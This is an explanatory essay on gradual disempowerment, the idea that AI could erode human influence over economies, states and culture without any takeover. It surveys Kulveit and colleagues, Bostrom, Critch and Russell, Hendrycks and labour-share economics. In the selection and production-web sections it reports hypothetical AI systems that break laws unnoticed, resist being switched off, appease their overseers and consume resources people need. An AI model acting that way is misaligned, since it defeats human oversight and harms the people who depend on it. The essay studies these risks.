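# How people could lose power to AI without a conflict

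## What would it mean for people to lose control without a conflict?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, with no sudden seizure of power. The worry is that artificial intelligence (AI) will come to work, make decisions and govern better or more cheaply than people, so that institutions stop depending on people and slowly stop serving them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea and gives the fullest statement of it.

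Imagine a rich democracy some decades from now. Elections take place on schedule and nobody tampers with the count. Most households own shares or receive a payment from the state, crime is low, and a typical family lives better than its grandparents did. Elected ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, have them draft those laws, and ask them what existing law requires. Shareholders can still replace a company's board, but when a board overrules its AI advisers, the share price falls because the advisers had the better strategy, so boards eventually stop overruling them. Nobody has taken anything from these people by force, but they could not change their country's direction if they wanted to. The example of the ministers follows a scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, and the example of the boards comes from *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

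All of this assumes AI that can replace people in nearly every role, including those that involve making decisions. AI in December 2026 falls short of that, but it already writes software and carries out long tasks with little supervision. In October, CBS News (2026), in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, remarked that big technology companies seemed to release a new AI assistant almost daily. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay written in San Francisco in November, reports that many circles there think AI that can build its own successors may be only a few months away.

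### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument in six steps:

1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, and these systems broadly deliver what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep the systems in line: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
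3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did and widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so a fault in one can worsen the others. Economic power can buy political influence, for example, which then brings more economic power.
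6. If many systems drift at the same time, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls that end point an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The paper starts from the claim that present institutions satisfy human wants to a fair degree, without claiming that they are just. 80,000 Hours supports this claim with the long record of growing populations, rising wealth and longer lives, but grants that the same institutions also produce wars and pollution.

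The argument depends mostly on the second step's distinction between explicit control and implicit alignment. People exercise explicit control when they deliberately steer institutions, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company, giving to a cause or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, service and attention. The paper's example is coffee. A customer can buy a cup almost anywhere in a rich country because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain running. They don't have to care about the customer, because the customer can pay, mainly with money earned from work.

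The labour share is a standard measure of this dependence. It is the part of national income paid for work rather than for owning things such as land, buildings and companies. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% in the United States, where it has been roughly steady for over a century, and they put consumer spending at about 70% of the American economy. So human work accounts for most production, and wages pay for much of what households buy. If AI does the work, by default that money no longer goes to workers, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

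States and cultures depend on people in similar ways. Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Customs and ideologies need people to adopt them and pass them on. This has limited the damage they can do, because one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

Explicit control also depends on implicit alignment more than it may seem to. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and boycotts work because the boycotters hold a good part of the money. If employers no longer needed workers, people could keep the legal right to strike, but striking would give them no leverage. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment may matter more than the visible institutions of democracy. It is also the hardest part of their argument to test, because no modern society has ever run without people. The nearest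 cases are partial ones, such as rentier states, which live mainly on income like oil revenue and need little from their taxpayers.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The sixth step covers outcomes that would affect people very differently. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. People are then twice as rich as before, but they don't control the other four fifths of economic activity. Economic growth would look strong throughout, which is one reason the shift would probably be easy to miss.

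They compare the possible future of human culture to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. With modern tools, these peoples produce more elaborate art than before, distribute it more widely and keep closer ties between tribes, yet they remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole might likewise be lively and well supplied but have little effect on where the wider world is heading.

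Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen inside a wealthy economy. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that food and housing become unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing. Businesses might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use, because other customers pay more. A state might treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage.

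The relative form does not automatically lead to the absolute form. A population that keeps a fifth of a vastly larger economy can feed itself many times over, and would go hungry only if something also eroded its property or its legal protection. The paper still calls the relative form a catastrophe, because it counts a permanent loss of the ability to direct resources as an enormous loss in itself. Readers who care mainly about welfare will disagree. Among the reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing, 80,000 Hours lists the view that such a future might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives, and it concedes that some versions could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management.

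Whether a loss of influence is permanent matters as much as how severe it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify. The analysis therefore separates how much influence people have at a given moment from the probability that a loss of it will last. If a country lets AI run its tax office for ten years but could take the job back in the eleventh, its people have little influence over the office during those ten years, but the probability that the loss will last may be quite low.

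### Takeover, power concentration and general loss

Discussions of AI risk often run three different outcomes together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom already had a place for each in a classification he published long before the current debate. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted the ways humanity could fail into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". A superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals that wipes out humanity is a bang. A small group that controls the first superintelligence and remakes the world to its own taste is a shriek. In a whimper, a technologically advanced civilisation evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have all but disappeared. (Crunches, in which humanity survives but never develops much further, matter less here.)

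A general loss of influence can happen without any person or AI system plotting it. Each AI system may do exactly what its user asks, and each user may have good reasons for asking, but their combined choices can still leave people in general with little say. This differs from a sudden takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and defeat the people who try to stop them. It also differs from power concentration, in which a few people gain power at the expense of the rest, as a ruler with an automated army might.

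The outcomes differ in who could still change course afterwards. After a takeover, the AI systems could, and after a coup, the new rulers could. After a general loss of influence, possibly no one could, because no one controls the overall process. The remedies differ too. Making AI reliably obedient would greatly reduce the risk of takeover, but it would not hinder a would-be dictator and might help one. It also would not change the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

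One outcome can lead to another. 80,000 Hours expects the first firms and politicians that adopt AI to gain power from it, and to lose control only later, when they no longer understand the systems well enough to redirect them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that people use the phrase "loss of control" in different ways. The AI company xAI, for example, applies it to a class of risk that it tracks by testing models for deception and flattery, and such tests examine a single model rather than a society.

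### When gains in AI power cost people power

AI could gain one kind of power without people losing any. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not do, from power-to, the ability to do a wide range of things. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, someone always loses by it. Power-to can grow without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and able to do much more, and the patients can do more too. The usual arguments about AI give reasons to expect that it will gain power-to, in the form of money, technology and energy, but this does not by itself imply that people will lose power.

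Bales then identifies two possibilities for what would have to be added. AI might acquire its power-to by taking something scarce, as when someone buys up the easily reached deposits of a metal and leaves less for others. A new mining technique, by contrast, enlarges the supply and may leave everyone better off. Or AI might use its power-to in ways that harm people, by gaining control over them or by reshaping the world so that it suits them less well. Decisions seem to belong with the scarce goods, because a budget, for example, has only one final version, and the finance minister doesn't settle it if an AI system in effect does.

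Bales distinguishes three ways people can lose power. Domination is being subject to illegitimate power, incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. A human dictatorship does not count as disenfranchisement, because a human being still makes the decisions. The prosperous democracy described earlier is a case of disenfranchisement without incapacitation, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. In Bales's own, more remote example, people keep the Earth and flourish on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, which depends partly on what is worth wanting.

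Bales's analysis only partly applies to the gradual scenario, because it assumes AI systems that actively seek power. Under that assumption, severe outcomes depend mostly on whether some systems have goals of very wide scope, such as making as much money as possible forever, rather than narrow ones, such as advising on one share trade in the next minute. Gradual disempowerment does not require such wide goals. Bales's introduction mentions a gradual route, in which AI spreads into so many areas that people struggle to understand and shape the world, but the paper then turns to takeover. In footnotes, he also allows that many systems with modest goals could together strip people of what they need, as locusts strip a field, but he leaves modelling these interactions to another paper. Kulveit and colleagues took up the gradual scenario a year later, though they described the incentives behind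 it and did not model in detail how many systems would interact.

The two works also draw different conclusions from human uselessness. Bales points out that AI far more capable than people would have little reason to dominate them, because it would not need their labour and their anger would not threaten it. Kulveit and colleagues see that same lack of need as the source of the problem. Both can be right, because an institution that has no use for people has no reason to enslave them or to feed them. Bales considers the arguments for radical disempowerment through takeover speculative.

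### How the idea developed

Bostrom thought a whimper might take a long time to play out, but he still considered it urgent because early choices could commit humanity to a course it could not later change. He had in mind an evolutionary process in which whatever spreads best comes to dominate, whether or not anyone values it.

*What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, brought the idea closer to existing technology. In its first scenario, the "whimper", machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure, which leads to a slow-rolling catastrophe. In the second, the "bang", training produces influence-seeking behavior that eventually causes sudden breakdowns. A 2023 taxonomy of risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as a forerunner, describes automated companies that trade mainly with one another until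 they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event ends or cripples humanity, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller AI-related harms weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and the erosion of rights feed on one another, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Writers often group the accumulative hypothesis with gradual disempowerment, and both proceed by small steps. But Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas in the relative form of gradual disempowerment society keeps functioning, so there need not be a crash to warn anyone.

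The 2025 paper combined these ideas into one argument about the economy, culture and the state. That July, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published a version under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as do Kulveit and colleagues. By autumn 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news through CBS, and Teslo was quoting an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought that once superintelligence arrives, the only path left is permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies.

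## Why would organisations hand decisions to AI that people could keep?

Ordinary management choices would be enough to move most decisions to AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that uses an AI system to write its advertisements. At first, staff give the system detailed descriptions and check its work. After a year of good results, they find it more efficient to ask for a whole new campaign based on past successes, and they stop checking because it takes time and rarely turns up a problem. Such an open-ended task needs wider permissions, so the company may give the system a bank account, control over other AI systems, and eventually the power to hire and fire.

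Competition can lead a whole industry to hand decisions to AI even if every manager in it would prefer to keep them. If an AI system can analyse a deal in seconds, the manager who reads the analysis before approving the deal becomes the slowest part of the process. A firm that skips this review answers customers sooner and pays fewer managers, and it can spend the savings on lower prices or expansion. Its rivals lose sales until they delegate too, or they shrink. But delegating only gives a firm this advantage if the AI decides well enough. Where one bad decision would lose more money than the time saved is worth, competition favours the firm that kept its managers.

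### Four incentives

Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for firms to adopt AI. The first is this competitive pressure, and the second is that AI is easy to copy. A company that wants another experienced buyer must recruit one or spend years training one, but it can run a second copy of an AI buyer for the price of the computing. The copy can work through the night and in any country, so investors have reason to prefer firms that can expand this way.

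The third reason is that governments regulate labour more heavily than AI. Minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax all raise the cost of employing people, and few equivalent costs apply to software that does the same job. A firm might therefore save money by replacing a worker with a slightly worse AI system. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as operating in a regulatory vacuum, which is a slight exaggeration, since consumer and discrimination law apply to a company whatever tools it uses. Legislators could also narrow the gap between labour and AI regulation.

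The fourth reason is falling investment in human skills. A law firm that expects AI to draft its contracts in five years has little reason to train junior lawyers in drafting now, and students have little reason to learn it. Fewer people will then be able to do the work or check it, which makes delegation more attractive. This can start before AI is good enough to take over, so even a mistaken forecast could leave an industry short of people who can make its decisions.

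### The production web

A slow firm is also a poor trading partner for a fast one. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) identifies direct dealings between AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as a new source of competition, alongside the advantage of delegating complex tasks on a large scale. Critch and Russell had already written a fictional story about where such dealings could lead in *TASRA* (2023).

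In the story, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that recommends decisions based on a firm's cash flow and messages. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly. One company adds a program that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Firms that insist on human workers can't match their automated rivals on price, and nearly all of them close or automate. For a while most people gain, because goods get cheaper and most of those who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on. Meanwhile, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, because automated partners make deals faster. Eventually they can supply each other with everything they need, forming what Critch and Russell call a "production web".

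The companies pursue a mix of profit, size, market share and status, goals that their software learned by imitating human business leaders. Once they need no human workers or customers, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. Auditors can't follow how the companies operate, and their own boards can't tell whether they serve people or merely appease them. By the time the danger is clear, people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

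The first half of this story requires little more than the competition already described. The second half requires owners to leave their profits in the companies, and governments to fail to regulate firms that occupy land and use electricity within their borders. Critch and Russell give the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real example. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes, and no company was primarily responsible. But people then stepped in and reversed the damage, which the characters in the story can no longer do.

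### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that competition would also shape what AI systems are like. He borrows three conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions can be met without genes, as they were by web browsers. Browsers differed in their features, developers built new versions on old ones, and users moved to the better products. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology as its rival, Google Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, and they could go through many generations in the time of one human generation.

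Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning ones whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one firm instructs its AI never to break the law and another instructs its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will do better whenever it can profit from breaking the law unnoticed. Its owner grows and other firms copy the design. In the same way, systems that are awkward to switch off will tend to outlast those that aren't.

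The three conditions imply that some designs will spread, but not which ones. Car models also vary, inherit from earlier models and sell at different rates, and cars have become much safer because buyers and regulators reward safety that they can measure. Hendrycks accepts that real usefulness helps an AI system spread, but he replies that merely seeming useful helps too, and that people who train AI can only reward answers they believe to be right. So harmful traits should spread most easily where buyers can't detect them or where the harm falls on someone else. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition. Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes less than Hendrycks's, because in their account people could lose influence even to AI systems that do exactly what they are asked.

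### How fast could delegation spread?

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose firms that delegate start with 1% of a market and grow faster than the rest by a constant rate g. The ratio of their share to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and grows as e^(gt), where t is the time in years. For them to reach 99% of the market, the ratio has to rise to 99, which is an increase of 9,801 times. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so this takes 9.19/g years:

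| Growth advantage (g) | From 1% to 50% of the market | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92 years | 184 years |
| 0.5 | 9 years | 18 years |

With the smaller advantage, delegating firms would still have only about a tenth of the market after 48 years, which leaves a lot of time for laws and tastes to change. The larger advantage would take them from a very small share of the market to nearly all of it in less than two decades.

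The model leaves out imitation, which would speed up the shift to AI. If 5% of the remaining human-run business also switched to delegation each year, the 184 years would fall to about 53. The model also holds g constant, although the advantage could grow as AI improves, or disappear after a few expensive accidents. It treats delegation as all or nothing, whereas a real firm might let AI set its prices and keep people in charge of hiring.

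### Competition between states

Governments face similar pressure from rival governments. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic planning or regulation to fall behind countries that give AI more power. *Anarchy as Architect*, an article by Morgan MacInnes and others in International Studies Quarterly (2024), offers a general theory of this pressure, in which "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". The Intelligence Curse, an essay series about AI and political power, explains the model behind the theory. Each possible society has a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness, and rivalry between states eliminates the uncompetitive societies, even those with high welfare. A new technology makes new kinds of society possible. Some of them may be better for people than any before, but if the most competitive ones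 are worse, states end up with those.

The Intelligence Curse takes an example from the article. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have them, and this elite dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron later allowed states to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread out, and economic inequality fell. Competition can therefore help or hurt ordinary people, depending on the technology. The worry is that AI would work like bronze, making a state strong without the help of most of its people.

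In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a related idea, a form of technological determinism. This is the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology, and scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise him, Dafoe argues that economic and military competition constrain what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time. For example, a town could keep human clerks for decades without changing how the great powers run their armies.

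There is some historical evidence for this kind of pressure. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied how nearly 160 countries adopted twenty major technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, over about two centuries. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states, which Milner and Solstad take as a sign of stronger competition. They think leaders who fear falling behind become more willing to overrule the domestic interests that usually block new technology. But adopting tractors is very different from handing government decisions to AI, and the study explains worldwide waves of adoption rather than what any one country does.

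Countries have responded to competition very differently. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, compare Meiji Japan, which modernised its state, with Qing China, which tried and failed. A state can suffer for not adapting to rivalry and still not adapt. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* adds that competition speeds up centralisation only where rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule. Beliefs about competition matter too. A collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) disputes the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between countries. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the contributors fear talk of a race could become self-fulfilling.

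Governments might delegate decisions to AI even without foreign rivals, because rulers could see advantages in AI officials. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such officials, if successfully controlled, would not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

### What weakens the pressure

Liability can reduce or reverse the advantage of delegating. If delegation adds five percentage points to a firm's growth but lawsuits over AI mistakes take away four, the growth advantage g falls to 0.01 and the market takes about 919 years to turn over. But the penalties have to be large enough to outweigh the gains. Breaking the law to earn $10 million is still profitable on average if the fine is $50 million and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, because the expected fine is $5 million.

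Regulation can do the same, and governments have often slowed new technology for much less noble reasons. Milner and Solstad describe how existing industries lobby governments to block new technologies, from railways to ride-hailing, and cite an estimate that the effect of lobbying equals half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. Professions that stand to lose from AI could lobby in the same way. But AI companies can lobby too, and they can spend more on it as they grow richer.

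Customers may also pay extra to deal with a person, which would keep some human-run businesses open indefinitely. This probably protects doctors and teachers more than purchasing managers, whose decisions customers never see. Market power also helps keep people in charge, because a monopolist can be slow without losing its customers. Internet Explorer lasted for years partly because Microsoft required it for some websites and stopped users from removing it. But even a monopolist with no competitors saves money by replacing its managers with AI.

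### Technologies that competitors restrained

Critch and Russell offer food and drug regulation as a precedent. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage mental health, although no single meal has a noticeable effect, so shoppers can't protect themselves by choosing carefully. The US Food and Drug Administration requires rigorous testing and makes grocery stores and pharmacies keep legible records. This probably works partly because the rules cover everyone who sells in the American market, so a careful company doesn't lose out to a careless one, and partly because inspectors can test the product itself.

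Rival states have restrained themselves as well. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each could detect the others' atmospheric tests from far away, and fallout harmed their own populations. They also gave up little military strength, because they could keep testing underground. France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

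Kulveit and colleagues doubt that limits on AI would hold up as well. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by getting around it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. They therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Drug testing has lasted for decades even though it sacrifices a lot of value by delaying every new medicine. But delegation is harder to inspect than a drug or a nuclear explosion. If a law required a named manager to approve every dismissal, inspectors could check each file for a signature, but they couldn't easily tell whether the manager had read the file before signing.

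## Could people still live from their wages if AI can do all work?

Once AI can do a job, the wage an employer will pay a person to do it depends on what the AI would cost. Economists who model an economy where AI can do every job mostly expect the labour share, the fraction of output paid as wages, to fall towards zero. They disagree much more about real wages, meaning how much food, housing and other things an hour's work can buy. Real wages can rise while the labour share falls, because the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, and output per worker can grow faster than the share shrinks.

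### Why wages have risen with capital so far

Economists describe production with a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

Y = A(αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is the weight of capital. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker. When σ is below one, capital and labour are mostly useful together, like excavators and drivers. When σ is above one, adding capital raises capital's share of income.

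In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. The table shows this wage, with the labour share in brackets, for A = 1, α = 0.5 and one unit of labour:

| Capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) |
| 9 | 1.62 (90%) | 1.00 (25%) | 0.50 (10%) |
| 100 | 1.96 (99%) | 2.75 (9%) | 0.50 (1%) |

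If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5, labour becomes the scarce input and workers receive nearly all the income. If σ is 2, labour's share falls to 9%, but wages are higher than at 0.5 because total output is much larger. Extra capital fails to raise wages only if machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States and about 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. It attributes most of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019 to better technology and more capital per worker. Machines have raised wages partly because production still requires people at some stage. The economist Phil Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that, in a sense, nobody has yet fully automated anything, counting the whole supply chain. Even for American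 computers and electronics, only about half of the income along the supply chain goes to capital.

Autor and Kausik also argue that automation can raise wages by lowering the labour share. When machines take over more tasks, workers receive a smaller share of a larger output, and their wages rise if capital is plentiful enough. They estimate that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve countries, and that the falling labour share accounts for about 16% of American wage growth over the period. They assume competitive markets, and would expect wages to fall if the labour share fell because firms gained market power.

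The 16% figure is less reliable than the principle. The calculation uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the unit of measurement. Capital of $250 per hour has a logarithm of 5.5 when measured in dollars but −1.4 in thousands of dollars, and changing the unit in this way can reverse the estimated effect. The principle holds in the table above, where a σ of 2 leads to higher wages and a lower labour share. But all the historical estimates are based on machines that could do only some tasks.

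### An economy where AI can do every job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute (the computing capacity available to run AI). For physical work, compute includes the energy needed. He assumes compute grows without limit.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, moving goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, literature and the work of academic economists. Suppose AI ran the power stations and factories while people made all the deliveries. As compute grew, more and more goods would wait for the same number of drivers. Deliveries would become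 so valuable that using AI for them too would be profitable. By this reasoning, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, although people may continue to work alongside it.

After that, compute and labour simply add up. With one type of worker and only bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H × CEU)

where Q is total compute, H is the number of workers, and CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the compute needed to replicate one worker. A now stands for the output from one more unit of compute. A firm that hires a bookkeeper frees the compute that would otherwise have done the bookkeeping, and can use it to make something else. Competition between employers therefore sets the wage at the value of the compute saved:

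W = A × CEU

If a worker can do several tasks, their wage depends on the one that would take AI the most compute, because doing that task saves the most compute.

Output keeps rising as compute (Q) grows, but wages stop rising because the wage formula does not contain Q. In the model, the supplementary jobs that AI leaves to people survive because they pay less than A × CEU, which is too little to make them worth automating. The headline of Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, mentions that these jobs survive but not that they pay so little.

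The cap on wages rises if AI also does science. Restrepo's extended model multiplies output by a level of technology that rises with compute, and his equations imply that wages rise by the same factor. Output grows faster than wages because it gains from both the better technology and the additional compute, so the labour share still approaches zero.

How wages reach their final level depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move between tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay. Workers who do the last task in their field that AI can't do may earn a large premium until AI can do it too.

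### What comparative advantage guarantees

People can still have a comparative advantage when AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 1,000 letters in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or answer 50 letters. The person is 100 times slower at contracts but only 20 times slower at letters. An hour of the person answering letters frees three minutes of the AI system's time, which is enough to draft five contracts. Hiring the person saves money as long as their hourly wage is below the cost of three minutes of AI.

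If the AI system costs $100 an hour, the person can earn up to $5 an hour. If it costs $10, the limit is 50 cents. Barnett (2025) makes this point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, against people who cite comparative advantage as a reason not to worry. Comparative advantage implies that both sides gain from trade, but not that people earn a subsistence wage, the minimum they need to survive. In Restrepo's model, the wage does not fall to zero, because compute always has another productive use and so never becomes free.

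Comparative advantage does even less to protect the labour share. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares workers to Italians. Trade makes Italians richer than they would be alone, but the rest of the world earns far more in total because it has far more people. In the same way, a fixed number of workers would earn a shrinking share of world income as the number of AI systems grew.

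### How small could the labour share become?

In Restrepo's model, the labour share can't exceed the share of human compute in all compute:

human compute / (total compute + human compute)

He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, eight billion people amount to 8 × 10^25. (Lichtenberg gives 10^18 for all brains combined, but that is the upper estimate for a single brain.) The limit on the labour share then depends on total compute:

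| Total compute, operations per second | Limit at 10^16 per person | Limit at 10^18 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 50% | 99% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% | 0.8% |

Restrepo puts the current total at 10^21, based on estimates from 2023. Compute would have to grow 80,000-fold from there to bring the limit down to 50%. That is a little over 16 doublings, or about 33 years if compute doubles every two years. How much compute matches a human brain is very uncertain, but even if it were a hundred times as much, this would add only about 13 years, or less than seven doublings.

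The calculation assumes that AI already does all bottleneck work, that all compute goes to productive use, and that all eight billion people work, including infants. It also assumes that replicating a worker takes as much compute as a brain performs. Much work probably needs far less, and better algorithms could reduce this further. If one worker's job took only 10^13 operations per second, human compute would be a thousand times smaller. The formula also leaves out buildings, land and ordinary machines, which already take a large part of national income, so the limit near 100% at 10^21 is not a forecast.

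The growth of compute is also an assumption. In *Discussion*, a response to the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which AI systems use, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Thompson and his co-authors think computing costs could even fall so slowly that firms stop finding it worthwhile to add compute. If total compute levelled off at 10^25, the limit would stay at 89%. However, they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

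### Work that people want a person to do

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI equal to a team of the world's best, available at any hour. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a counterexample, since spectators pay in large part to see humans struggle. They add that such demand for humans may not preserve labour's share of income, because the economy could still grow without limit if AI did only a large enough subset of tasks.

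Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls such work the relational sector. In the interview with Patel, he described an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print by a human artist much more than one by AI. When the print was one of 500, the price of the human work fell a lot, but the price of the AI work did not. Imas thinks this preference may distinguish workers from horses, which people valued only for what they could do.

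A mild preference of this kind could be enough to keep the labour share high. Forethought's essay gives an example in which satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction, but people have less and less use for more of them. With L fixed at 1, workers receive about 9% of all spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

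The essay still concludes that the labour share will probably collapse. People may not tire of machine-made goods as a whole, because new ones keep appearing. In the interview with Patel, Trammell gives the example of a medieval Mongolian who predicts that, once everyone has enough horses, yoghurt and yurts, people will spend the rest of their money on singers, when in fact they spent it on things the Mongolian had never heard of. Spending on weapons or lawsuits may not level off either, because each side wants more than its rival. People also have limited time, so spending an evening at a human concert means missing whatever entertainment AI has invented.

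Arts, entertainment and recreation make up about 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%. The relational sector could be much larger than this, because Imas also counts doctors who deliver a diagnosis in person after AI has done everything else. But even a high labour share would not help most people if a few famous performers received nearly all of it.

### Could wages fall before AI can do everything?

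Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI. If 1% of them left the AI economy and produced things the old way, they would earn what they earned before. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers in the most productive way, so they must earn at least as much in the AI economy as they did before.

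However, he starts from an economy with no compute and no automation. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain starting from today's partly automated economy. They cite research showing that wages fall when machines take over the parts of a job that need the most expertise. They also warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

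*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows why the starting point matters. The paper splits work into small tasks and ranks them by the compute each requires. In its model, machines can do more of the tasks as technology advances, while people can always do all of them. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution is below one), so a shortage in any task holds back the rest.

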